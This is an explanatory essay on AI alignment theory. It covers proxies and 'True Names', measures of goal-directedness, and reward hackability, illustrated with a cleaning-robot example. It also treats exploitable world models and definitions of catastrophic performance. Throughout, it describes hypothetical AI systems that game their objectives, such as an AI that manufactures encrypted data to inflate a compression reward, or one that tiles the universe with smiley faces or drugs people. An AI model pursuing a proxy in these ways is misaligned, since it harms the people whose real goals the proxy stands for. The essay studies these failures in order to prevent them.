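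- how quickly the system reaches it compared with the best possible policy;
- how well the assumption that the system is pursuing the goal explains its actions.

He added a score for how well a simple mechanical model explains the same behaviour, and he called the collection sufficient statistics.

Wentworth objected in the comments that Shimi could justify this name only by showing that no other fact about the system could bear on how goal-directed it is once someone knows the numbers. Shimi conceded that he had no argument for this, but thought the claim was still useful because it raised concrete questions for further research.

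Wentworth then pointed to a fault in the explainability score. The score uses action values, where the value of an action is the total reward expected to follow from it. At each step, it calculates a deviation, which is the difference between the values of the best action and the chosen action, divided by the value of the best action. If the best action is worth 10 and the system chooses one worth 8, the deviation is 0.2. Adding 90 to every value doesn't change the goal, because the same actions are still better by the same amounts. But the values are now 100 and 98, so the deviation drops to 0.02 and the system appears ten times closer to pursuing the goal.

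This might cause no trouble in ordinary use, since a researcher would pick one scale and keep to it. But Wentworth argued that optimising the score would add a big constant to the values. He concluded that Shimi's numbers were proxies, just as the number of times a human presses an approval button is a proxy for how good an AI's actions are. Shimi agreed with him after they talked privately.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure without this fault. In their simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves one way. To test whether the mouse wants the cheese, they take the most random policy for each level of competence that a cheese-seeking mouse could have. In this example, that policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(β × utility). They choose the β that best predicts the real mouse, and the score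 is the improvement over a prediction that each direction is equally likely. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

Doubling the utility of cheese doesn't change this score, because halving β gives the same prediction. MacDermott and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the utility doesn't change it either. A simpler method that fixes β at 1 fails this test. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, the average log-probability is −0.13 with the original utility and −0.018 with the doubled one, so the mouse seems to want the cheese more only because the numbers are bigger.

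A score can also stay the same when it should change. The proof allows multiplication by any nonzero number, including −1, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely a policy's performance is to be an accident. Finding out whether the mouse likes cheese requires a different measure. The invariance test should therefore also check that the score changes when something that matters changes.

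### Rival formulas

MacDermott and colleagues say they could have given a negative score to any policy that does worse than random behaviour, but chose the unsigned version for simplicity. Both versions are reasonable, yet they give opposite results for the mouse that runs away.

Wentworth, commenting on Shimi's post, treats this kind of choice as a warning sign. He argues that if several formulas seem equally plausible but are not mathematically equivalent, at least one of them is wrong, and nobody yet understands the concept well enough to quantify it. Shimi later compared the things people believe about a concept to a set of equations, and an adequate definition to a solution. If there are many solutions, it is misleading to present one of them as the definition.

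To apply the test, the designer asks for a reason for each operation in the formula. Wentworth asked why Shimi had used maximums and averages instead of, say, a weighted average or a logarithm. The same question applies to parameters with no obvious value. Shimi compared the system with a trained policy that had to outperform random behaviour by some factor, and wrote that he had no idea how to choose it.

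Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that entropy, the measure of uncertainty from which mutual information is built, is the only measure that meets three conditions, apart from the choice of unit. The measure must vary continuously with the probabilities, increase with the number of equally likely outcomes, and give the same total when someone splits one choice into successive ones.

Even so, mutual information passes the uniqueness test for one purpose and fails it for another. As a test of whether anything leaks, it has no real rivals, because any correct test of independence gives the same verdict. As a measure of how bad a leak is, it does. Suppose the secret is a string of ten random bits, with 1,024 possible values, and compare two leaks:

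| Leak | Information leaked | Adversary's chance of guessing the whole secret |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals the whole secret one time in ten, otherwise nothing | 1 bit | 10.1% |
| Always reveals the first two bits | 2 bits | 0.4% |

A designer who minimises the number of bits leaked would pick the first leak, which makes the adversary about 26 times more likely to get the whole secret. Leaking nothing is a sufficient condition for secrecy here, but leaking fewer bits is only a proxy for it.

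Wentworth also suggests looking at many different instances of a concept. If a formula is the concept's True Name, people should be able to extract the same formula from any instance. Such agreement is some evidence that the formula doesn't depend on one person's arbitrary choices.

### The highest-scoring case

People usually check a definition against typical examples. An optimiser picks the option with the highest score, which may be nothing like them. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia with many articles on AI alignment, describes how this goes wrong:

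1. A programmer considers a set of options and finds that option A scores highest.
2. The programmer judges that A is also good, and decides to build an AI that maximises the score.
3. The AI searches a larger set, which contains an option B that the programmer never considered.
4. B scores higher than A and is much worse.

The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber suggested giving an AI the goal of maximising how much better it gets at compressing what it observes. He expected this to motivate science and art, since both involve finding patterns. Arbital recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, replied that the AI would do better by building objects that encrypt long runs of 1s or 0s and later reveal the key. A million encrypted bits look random, so the AI can't compress them until it has the key. It can then replace them with the key and a short note that the message was a million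 1s. Discovering a law of physics would rarely save that many bits, and the AI can repeat the trick any number of times.

Sometimes the highest-scoring case fits the definition but is a freakish example of it. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* discusses Bill Hibbard's suggestion that AIs learn the goal of making humans smile from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful AI would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Limiting the score doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Edge instantiation* points out that even if every acceptable outcome scores 1 and everything else scores 0, an AI maximising its expected score could still do something extreme to make a score of 1 more likely.

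An objective can give good outcomes high scores and still give its highest score to a bad one. If an AI made people truly happy, they would smile more than they do now. But Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* suggests that the number of smiles in that outcome might be only about 10⁻³⁰ of what is possible, and the outcome with the most smiles contains no happiness at all. Checking that the best outcomes score well therefore doesn't show that the highest-scoring outcomes are good. Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger's definition of alignment at optimum does address this, because it requires every model that performs as well as possible on the objective to be aligned with what people want.

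The test should also assume that the optimiser knows every fact the definition depends on. Arbital describes an AI whose target is whatever human brains want, as formally defined. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it treats human protests as evidence about its target and behaves cautiously. Later it scans a brain in detail and discovers that, by the definition, the best thing it can do is feed people heroin. The protests then give it no new information. The definition was wrong from the start and looked safe only because the AI knew so little about brains.

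In the secure device example, a device that is switched off leaks nothing, so it gets a perfect score. It really is secure, which supports the definition of secrecy, but nobody can use it. So a True Name for one concept doesn't cover the other things the designer wants.

Finding something terrible that scores high under a definition is strong evidence against the definition. Failing to find such a case is much weaker evidence in its favor, because the search depends on the same imagination that missed the encryption trick.

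### Proof and observation

Wentworth's "acid test" for a True Name is to prove, mathematically and empirically, that systems that satisfy the definition also have the other properties people expect of the concept. When secrecy is measured by mutual information, the designer can prove that processing a signal never increases what it reveals, and that an adversary's guesses don't improve when the mutual information is zero. Neither fact is part of the formula, so each supports it independently.

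MacDermott and colleagues tested their measure of goal-directedness with proofs and an experiment. They proved that random behaviour scores 0, that a uniquely optimal policy gets the highest possible score, and that a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect. They then trained agents in CliffWorld, a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal square without being blown off a cliff. When they replaced more of an agent's actions with random ones, its score fell towards 0, as expected.

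In a second experiment, the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The agents still behaved optimally, but their scores for that goal fell, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying. When the researchers instead used the method to search for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agents were heading for the nearest goal squares, so they looked strongly directed towards those squares alone.

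MacDermott and colleagues list cases where the measure doesn't match the concept. If it is applied only to a system's own actions, every policy that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. If it leaves out what the system's goal is about, the score may be misleadingly low. Two almost identical policies can also get very different scores if a different first move leads them to spend their time in different places. The researchers therefore treat the score as evidence that depends on which variables were chosen, and warn that a low score doesn't show that a system has no goals.

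In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi had already written that the main uncertainty was whether anyone could formalise the behaviour of goal-directed systems at all, though he had seen no convincing argument that it was impossible. Rajcic and Søgaard have since argued in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

One of their counterexamples replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so random and optimal behaviour are the same. They say that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed then depends on how one models the situation. This is a weak objection to MacDermott and colleagues' definition, because the definition gives every policy a score of 0 when every outcome has the same utility, which seems right.

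Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any piece, or just relief from hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win in under an hour. Each goal can be made more specific, and the same behaviour often fits several versions. The CliffWorld agents, for example, were optimal for the larger goal but looked at least as strongly directed towards a smaller one. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score only indicates how well a formal model fits a system.

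A goal-directedness score that depends on the choice of variables may be good enough for a researcher who compares two agents using the same variables. That dependence would be a serious weakness in a legal limit on goal-directedness, because a developer who could choose the variables could lower the score without changing the system.

Some researchers look inside the system instead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that behavioural experiments can identify an agent's goal in principle, but only under strong assumptions. The agent must maximise utility optimally and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be someone who sees everything and can design those environments. The paper looks for goal-related information in the model's internal states. Rajcic and Søgaard think such methods still have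 trouble separating a goal from a more detailed version of it.

### Near zero in practice

Even a perfect definition is useful only if someone can tell whether a system meets it, and nobody can confirm zero mutual information from a finite sample. If two unconnected fair coins are tossed three times each and both come up heads, heads, tails, the mutual information calculated from these tosses is 0.918 bits, the same as for the leaky device, although the true value is zero. A larger sample gives a better estimate, but it can't rule out a dependence that appears only in very rare cases.

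Engineers can avoid part of this problem by reasoning from the design. No program can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop, yet programmers routinely write loops that they can prove will stop. Similarly, device designers can choose components whose independence they can prove from a model of the circuit.

The leak also doesn't have to be exactly zero. If a signal leaks I bits, an adversary's chance of guessing the secret goes up by at most √(I × ln 2 / 2). A leak of 0.0001 bits adds at most 0.6 percentage points. If the leak is small enough, the worst case is small too, as it is for a proxy that is close to the target everywhere.

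The formula can't show whether the model of the device is accurate. The casing may vibrate in a way that reveals the secret, or two components may affect each other through a magnetic field that nobody included in the model. An adversary may also learn the secret by combining signals. Let the secret and the radio signal be independent random bits, and let the device draw extra power only when the two differ. Neither the radio signal nor the power use alone reveals anything about the secret, but someone who has both can always work it out. The designers therefore need zero mutual information between the secret and everything the adversary can observe, taken together.

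So the definition rules out failures caused by unexpected methods of analysing known signals, but signals missing from the model can still cause failures. This is the same problem as the unlisted feature, although designers can at least use the proof's explicit assumptions to work out where to look when something leaks.

### Whether alignment needs True Names

Scott Garrabrant mostly agrees with Wentworth's essay but doubts that robustness to optimisation defines a True Name. He thinks robustness is a consequence of something deeper, just as being hard to push is a consequence of inertia and doesn't define it. Wentworth largely accepted this, though he thought robustness might still be a sufficient condition. If Garrabrant is right, the concept of a True Name doesn't yet have a formal definition that captures it, and the four tests check for consequences of being a True Name rather than for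 what defines one.

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, argued in November 2022 that alignment doesn't require robust grading. An AI that searches for the plan with the highest grade will favour plans that fool the grader, so its grader has to be robust to that search. A person who cares about a friend has a flawed idea of what is good for the friend, and a clever enough plan could exploit those flaws. But the person has no reason to look for that plan, because fooling themselves wouldn't help the friend. On this view, an AI could have good values that influence its decisions even if none of them is a perfect definition.

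How far this helps depends on how widely the AI searches, because choosing the option with the highest estimate favours overestimated options, even if nobody is looking for errors. Arbital gives an example with ten options. Five are worth $10 each, with estimates typically off by about $2. The other five lose $20 each, with estimates typically off by about $100. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest estimate belongs to a bad option about nine times in ten, even though every estimate is right on average. An AI that wants the best option would still usually choose a bad one, unless it discounted the uncertain estimates. Turner's argument is strongest for an AI that considers a few plans suggested by its values, and weaker for one that compares millions. It also doesn't help a designer who has already set a system to maximise a formula.

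The most ambitious use of the idea would be to find a True Name for human values, though Wentworth adds "insofar as such a thing exists". People's preferences are partly inconsistent and easy to manipulate. Deciding what an AI should do about that is a question of values, so a formula can't settle it neutrally. For example, telling the AI to do whatever people will approve of afterwards would reward it for changing what they approve of.

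Wentworth answers that designers may not need to write the values down. They could instead define a *pointer*, a process that generates the right values, much as a competitive market generates useful nails although nobody has a formula for one. Critics reply that markets do this only within limits, and fail if a producer is clever enough to get round them. Wentworth thinks those limits support the approach, because the mathematical theory of markets specifies the conditions under which markets work. No one has yet stated the equivalent conditions for human values.

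## Checking whether the proxy can reverse the right ordering

Designers who can't find a True Name can settle for a proxy that never goes up when the target goes down. One counterexample is enough to rule a proxy out, so they look for two options that the proxy and the target rank in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues define the test for reinforcement learning. A policy's *return* is the total reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. Let J₁(π) be the return of a policy π under the true reward, and J₂(π) its return under the proxy. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

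J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

The proxy and the true reward are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. A tie under either reward doesn't count as a reversal. Whether the rewards are unhackable depends on the environment and on which policies the designer includes.

The definition covers every pair of policies, including mediocre ones, because training often stops before it reaches the best policy, and nobody can predict which policies it will pass through.

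Two kinds of proxy never reverse the right ordering. A *trivial* reward gives every policy the same return, so it offers no guidance. An *equivalent* reward ranks all policies as the true reward does, but designers usually turn to a proxy because they can't write down an equivalent reward. They need to know whether any useful proxy that isn't equivalent also avoids reversals.

One candidate is a *simplification*, a proxy that loses some of the true objective's distinctions between policies but never adds or reverses any. Policies with equal true returns must have equal proxy returns, and at least one pair with different true returns must have equal proxy returns. Letter grades simplify exam marks in this way.

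### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the test with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each room has a value, and the value of a plan is the sum over the rooms it cleans. There are eight possible plans:

| Rooms cleaned | Number of rooms | Score for attic and bedroom only | Score for attic only | Value if rooms are worth 1, 1.5, 2 | Value if rooms are worth 1, 1.5, 3 |
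|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Suppose first that every room is worth 1, so the true value of a plan is the number of rooms it cleans. If the owner rewards the robot only for cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no plan scores below a plan that cleans fewer rooms, so the proxy is unhackable. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning just the attic scores 1 and cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0, although two clean rooms are better than one. This is the only reversal among the 28 pairs of plans, but one is enough to make the proxy hackable.

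Now suppose the rooms have different values and the owner counts clean rooms. The count never reverses the order if the values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but it can if they are 1, 1.5 and 3. In that case, cleaning the attic and bedroom scores 2 and is worth 2.5, while cleaning only the kitchen scores 1 and is worth 3. For three rooms, counting avoids such reversals exactly when the two least valuable rooms are together worth at least as much as the most valuable one.

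Only one of the two safe proxies is a simplification. Counting the cleaned rooms when they are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 gives some plans of different value the same score and keeps the rest in order. Rewarding only the attic and bedroom when all rooms are worth 1 gives cleaning the attic a score of 1 and cleaning the kitchen a score of 0, although the owner has no preference between them. That difference is harmless here, but it keeps the proxy from being a simplification.

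Skalse and colleagues infer from these cases a working rule that the details a proxy omits must not together outweigh any detail it keeps. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1, the proxy can omit the kitchen, which doesn't outweigh either of the other rooms, but it can't omit both the bedroom and the kitchen, because together they outweigh the attic.

They offer the rule as an intuition, and it can fail when the kept details are close in value. Suppose the attic is worth 1.1, the bedroom 1 and the kitchen 0.5, and the proxy omits only the kitchen. The kitchen is worth less than either of the other rooms, but the proxy still reverses the right ordering. It scores cleaning the attic alone at 1.1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen at 1, although the bedroom and kitchen are together worth 1.5. If the proxy copies the true values of the rooms it keeps and the robot can clean any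 set of rooms, the exact condition is stricter. The omitted rooms must together be worth no more than the smallest difference between two unequal proxy scores, which is 0.1 here.

A designer with a short list of options can sort them by proxy score and look for a reversal, where an option is better than one with a higher score. The designer only has to judge which of two options is better, so this doesn't require a formula for the target. If the list is too long to check in full, a single reversal is still enough to show that the proxy can get the ordering wrong, but a partial search that finds none can't rule this out.

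### Why randomising removes the guarantee

The verdicts on the robot assume that each plan either cleans a room or doesn't. If the robot can also choose at random, both safe proxies fail:

| True values | Proxy | Plan with the higher score | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | Attic and bedroom only | Clean the attic half the time (score 0.5, value 0.5) | Always clean the kitchen (score 0, value 1) |
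| 1, 1.5, 2 | Number of rooms | Always clean the attic (score 1, value 1) | Clean the kitchen 90% of the time (score 0.9, value 1.8) |

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Their theorem applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions. If a set of policies contains an open set, then any two rewards that are unhackable and non-trivial on that set are equivalent on it.

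A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy and every other policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. The set of all policies, including those that randomise, meets this condition. On such a set, a proxy that ranks at least one policy above another must either rank every pair correctly or reverse the order of at least one pair.

The proof uses *visit counts*. A policy's visit count for an action in a state is the average number of times it takes that action there, with later visits counting for less.

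1. A policy's return is the sum of its visit counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Return is therefore linear in the visit counts.
2. In the space of visit counts, the policies with the same true return lie on a flat surface. So do the policies with the same proxy return.
3. If the two surfaces through a policy are different, some small change to its visit counts raises one return and lowers the other. The open set includes the policy that results, so the rewards are hackable.
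4. If the rewards are unhackable, the surfaces must coincide. Because they are flat, the two rewards then agree on every tie throughout the set. Since neither reverses the other, they rank all the policies identically.

To illustrate step 3 with numbers, suppose the robot cleans each room half the time. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, and the proxy is the same except that it gives nothing for the kitchen. If the robot cleans the attic 10 percentage points less often and the kitchen 20 points more often, the true return rises by 0.1 and the proxy return falls by 0.1. The opposite change raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. A change of this kind exists unless the two rewards point in the same direction.

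The theorem applies even when the designer considers only policies whose proxy return is close to the highest possible, so the reversals are not limited to bad policies that a competent program would never learn. It also applies to policies that are almost deterministic, such as those that choose one action at least 99 per cent of the time in every state. The theorem covers both sets of policies because each contains an open set.

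### Hackable does not mean hacked

The theorem proves only that a reversed pair of policies exists. It doesn't prove that training will move from the better policy to the worse one, or that the difference between them matters. So it doesn't imply that optimisation will ruin every imperfect proxy, as people sometimes think.

Suppose all three rooms are worth 1 and the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0.99 for the kitchen. Cleaning only the attic, 99.5 per cent of the time, scores 0.995 and is worth 0.995. Always cleaning only the kitchen scores 0.99 but is worth 1. The proxy is hackable because it reverses the order of these two policies, but any such reversal loses less than 0.01 of a room's value, and a robot that maximises the score cleans the whole house.

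Maximisation can also work well when the reversals are larger. When the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 3 and the owner counts clean rooms, the plan that cleans everything still scores highest. The reversal causes harm if the kitchen takes as long as the other two rooms together and the robot has time only for the kitchen or for those two. The robot then cleans the attic and bedroom, which together are worth 0.5 less than the kitchen.

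Skalse and colleagues describe hackability as "far from a guarantee of hacking" and consider their definition arguably too strict. The definition treats both directions of disagreement between proxy and true reward alike, although a behaviour with a low proxy score and a high true value is usually no threat. In their example, an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change on the way. The exception is a simple behaviour of this kind that appears early in training, when a high true reward may lead the designer to trust the proxy. The true reward may then fall as training continues.

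They nevertheless conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so can't be optimised safely. The claim about safety doesn't follow from the theorem alone, because the kitchen reward of 0.99 is hackable but safe to maximise. They also recommend validating a policy optimised for a learned reward before deploying it, which is sensible whether or not the reward is hackable.

The theorem applies more directly when a designer rewards a robot for a narrow task and hopes this won't harm the other things people value. If people's wider values are the true reward and the task reward is the proxy, there are two policies where the one that does the task better is worse overall. The designer still has to find out whether the robot could reach such a policy and how much worse it would be.

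### Finite sets of policies

The theorem doesn't cover finite sets of more than one policy, such as the deterministic policies in a finite environment, because even a small change to a policy can take it outside the set. Skalse and colleagues claimed that for any true reward, and any finite set in which at least two policies have different visit counts, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward.

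*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the visit counts must not all lie on a single line. For example, a robot's only choice might be to clean the attic never, every second day or daily. Any reward that depends on this choice must favour either more cleaning or less. A proxy therefore ranks the three policies exactly as the true reward does, ranks them in reverse, or gives them all the same return.

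With the extra condition, the original proof works. It gradually changes the true reward into its opposite, along a path that avoids trivial rewards. Every strict ranking must reverse by the end of the path, and because the change is gradual, two returns must become equal before they swap places. The proxy is the reward at the first such tie. If the visit counts lie on a line, every pair ties at the same point on the path, where the reward is trivial. The correction is small because most sets of policies that a designer would consider meet the condition.

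The result guarantees that some unhackable proxy exists, but the designer can't choose freely which distinctions it drops. In one of Skalse and colleagues' examples, an agent moves between two rooms and decides at each step where to go next. It starts in either room with equal probability, and each step counts half as much as the one before. Suppose the true reward ranks its four deterministic policies from worst to best like this:

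| Policy | Return under one possible proxy |
|---|---|
| Always go to room A | 1 |
| Stay in the current room | 1 |
| Always go to room B | 3 |
| Switch rooms every time | 5 |

This proxy ties the two worst policies and keeps the others in order. But any proxy that ties the two middle policies without reversing any other pair must tie all four. So a designer who thinks the difference between staying put and always going to room B is unimportant can't leave out only that difference.

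The finite case also offers less protection than it seems to, because a designer who relies on it must make sure that the system never randomises, and many training methods randomise to explore.

### When the environment is wrong instead

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same test to models of the environment. An agent may have the right reward but plan with a simulator that slightly mispredicts the effects of its actions. The simulator is *exploitable* if one policy does better than another in the simulator but worse in reality. On any set of policies that contains an open set, two models that are neither trivial nor equivalent are always exploitable. Restricting the policies to a finite set helps less here than it does for rewards, because even with non-collinear visit counts there may be no useful model that avoids reversals.

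The paper therefore also proposes a tolerance. Two models are ε-exploitable if some pair of policies has opposite orders and the gap is larger than ε in both. Small reversals no longer count. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let δ be the largest error in the simulator's probability for any event at the next step. The *effective horizon* is 1/(1 − γ), where each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. No reversal larger than ε is possible if the effective horizon is at most

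H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, H is 11. If a simulator's error about the next step never exceeds one percentage point, we can use it to plan about 11 steps ahead before a reversal larger than 1 becomes possible. Reducing δ to 0.0001 extends the horizon to 101 steps.

The same kind of argument gives a tolerance for rewards. If the proxy is wrong by at most c at each step and the effective horizon is h, no policy's return is wrong by more than ch. The two gaps in an ε-reversal add up to more than 2ε, but they can't add up to more than the combined errors for the two policies, which are at most 2ch. So if ch is at most ε, no reversal can be larger than ε. For example, if the proxy is wrong by at most 0.01 per step over a horizon of 100 steps, no reversal can be larger than 1.

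### Distance and regret

Researchers have also tried to measure how far a proxy is from the true reward. Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't work well, because two rewards can have very different values and still rank every policy the same way. For example, doubling a reward or adding a potential-based shaping reward doesn't change the ranking.

EPIC, a distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2021, removes the effect of shaping and then uses correlation, which ignores scale. They also derived a bound on *regret*, the gap between the best available true return and the true return of the policy the optimiser produces. STARC, a later family of distances, also puts rewards into a standard form before comparing them. A STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, so a large distance means that a loss is possible.

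For the cleaning robot, the angle between the lists of room values is a simple distance of this kind. An angle of zero means that the proxy is a rescaled copy of the true reward. The last column below gives the largest share of the achievable value that the robot could lose when it picks a plan with the highest proxy score:

| True values | Proxy values | Angle | Reversal among the eight plans? | Largest possible loss |
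|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | 35° | No | 33% |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 55° | Yes | 67% |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 15° | No | 0% |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 25° | Yes | 0% |

These criteria can give different results for the same proxy. The proxy in the first row is unhackable, but the robot may leave the kitchen dirty because cleaning it adds nothing to the score. The proxy in the last row is hackable, but the robot cleans everything. With an unhackable proxy, increasing the score won't make things worse, but the result may still be far from the best one.

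The losses also depend on what the robot can do. The last row's loss is zero only because the robot has time for every room. A designer who reports a reward's regret should therefore say which options were available to the robot.

### Low test error and high regret

Many rewards are learned from data. People score or compare examples, and a program fits a reward to their judgements. The designer then measures the reward's *test error*, the average mistake on new examples from the same source.

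*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) examines what a low test error guarantees. It uses normalised regret, which is regret divided by the gap between the best and worst possible returns, as explained in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026). Fluri and colleagues proved that a sufficiently low test error guarantees low regret for a given source of data. But for any fixed level of error the designer accepts, there are sources of data for which a reward can meet that level and still permit a policy with high regret.

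The explanation is *coverage of the training data*, meaning how often the data include the situations a policy could bring about. Let t be the average test error and each policy's return be its average reward per step.

1. Suppose that no policy spends more than M times as large a share of its time in any situation as that situation's share of the data.
2. The average error along any policy's path is then at most Mt, because each error counts at most M times as heavily as it did in the test.
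3. The bound for a measure that is close to the target everywhere now applies with e = Mt, so regret is at most 2Mt.

With t = 0.001 and M = 10, the loss is at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. But suppose one kind of answer makes up one in 100,000 of the examples, and a language model can learn to give it every time. M is then 100,000, and the bound rises to 200, which guarantees nothing. If the learned reward gives this answer 1 when it deserves 0, the mistake adds only 0.00001 to the test error. If every other answer scores below 1, a model that maximises the reward gives the worthless answer every time.

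A report of test error therefore also needs to state which situations the test examples cover. More test examples from the same source make the estimate of t more precise, but they don't reduce M. To reduce M, the designer has to collect examples of the rare situations that an optimiser could make common.

### Is the ordering test too strict?

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls the requirement that a proxy be unhackable "clearly too restrictive" and says that only a proxy equivalent to the true reward up to scaling can meet it. This slightly overstates the theorem, which applies only when the set of policies contains an open set, and equivalent rewards may also differ by a constant or by potential-based shaping. But the practical point holds for systems that can randomise, since few designers can write down a reward that ranks every policy correctly.

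Laidlaw and colleagues also want a definition of reward hacking to separate reasonable proxies from rewards that were never any good. Hackability doesn't separate them, because both the true reward multiplied by minus one and the proxy that gives the kitchen 0.99 instead of 1 are hackable. They add that a definition needs a threshold below which a result counts as hacking, since a mediocre result isn't necessarily a hacked one. They use the base policy's true return as that threshold.

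They also reject a limit on the error at each step, because in many realistic cases of reward hacking the proxy and true reward differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, so no useful limit holds. A designer who can establish such a limit gets a strong guarantee, but many designers won't be able to.

The ordering test is still useful for finding concrete pairs of behaviours that the proxy ranks in the wrong order. For each pair, the designer can ask how easily the system could reach the worse behaviour and how much worse the outcome would be. If even the worst reversal makes only a tiny difference, the proxy may be good enough.

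### When a worse result is a catastrophe

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy object instead that we can know a proxy is hackable without knowing whether the policy it produces will be beneficial, harmful or catastrophic. Similarly, high regret doesn't mean a policy is harmful, because the policy can fall far short of the best possible result and still be better than having no system.

They propose two reference points. *Baseline value* is the expected true return if nobody deploys the agent, and anything lower is detrimental. *Orthogonal value* is the expected true return when the state of the world is unrelated to what the designer wants. Formally, the states form a random sequence that is independent of the true reward and has the simplest distribution, the one that the shortest computer program can describe.

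Let B be the baseline value, O the orthogonal value and V the agent's expected true return. For a number η between 0 and 1, performance is *η-catastrophic* if

V ≤ ηO + (1 − η)B.

At η = 0, the outcome is no better than it would have been without the agent. At η = 1, the agent has undone all the benefits that people had built up or could expect without it. A robot that knocks over a vase does slightly worse than baseline, so this counts as catastrophic only if η is very small.

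Marklund and colleagues calculate the baseline and orthogonal values for a 48-by-48 grid with one desirable square and one undesirable square. Human activity has already brought the state close to the desirable square and tends to bring it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from later improvement. The orthogonal value is 0. An agent with a return of 8.5 is beneficial because it exceeds the baseline, even if a better agent could have reached 9. A return of 7 loses about 10 per cent of the gap between the baseline and orthogonal values, and a return of 3.9 loses half.

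Their more intuitive example is a player who has spent a long time building a city in the game Minecraft. Rearranging the blocks at random would destroy the city. That would be a catastrophe for the player, but still better than the worst possible world, which for a player with a phobia might be a city of giant spiders. Marklund and colleagues therefore prefer orthogonal value to the worst case, because they are concerned with systems that destroy valuable things as a by-product, and a malicious system would do worse.

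Orthogonal value depends on the choice of programming language, and the argument that every very simple distribution would be catastrophic in Minecraft is informal. The definition of catastrophic performance also averages over the designer's uncertainty. On the grid, an agent with a 99 per cent chance of a return of 9 and a 1 per cent chance of 0 averages about 8.9. This is above the baseline, so the definition doesn't count the agent's performance as catastrophic, despite the risk of losing everything. A designer who cares about that risk needs a separate limit on the probability of a zero return.

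### Conditions that lead to catastrophe

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues calculate how much a designer would have to tell a capable agent to avoid catastrophe. Their main theorem assumes the following:

- The objective scores outcomes rather than actions, and the designer fixes it before the agent learns about the environment.
- The agent then finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.
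- The true reward of each outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution, so knowing that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other.
- What the designer wants is independent of what the agent is able to bring about.

Under these conditions, an agent performs at or above a safety threshold V only if the proxy contains at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. Here p is the *attainability* of the most attainable outcome, meaning the average probability that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried. The other factor is

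D = V log₂(V/u) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − u)),

where u is a number slightly above the average true reward that an agent earns by maximising the best objective unrelated to the designer's wishes. D grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

The division by p is there because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent can reach, and so has to describe more than one safe outcome. If each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being reachable, the designer needs to list about a billion safe ones to expect that the agent can reach one of them.

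With V = 0.5 and u = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. That is a lot of human judgement but not an impossible amount of data. Marklund and colleagues reach a much larger figure for a coding agent by supposing that specifying one outcome in full might take terabytes and that a sufficient list might contain millions or billions of outcomes. The formula comes from the theorem, but the conclusion that safe specification is out of reach depends on informal estimates like these.

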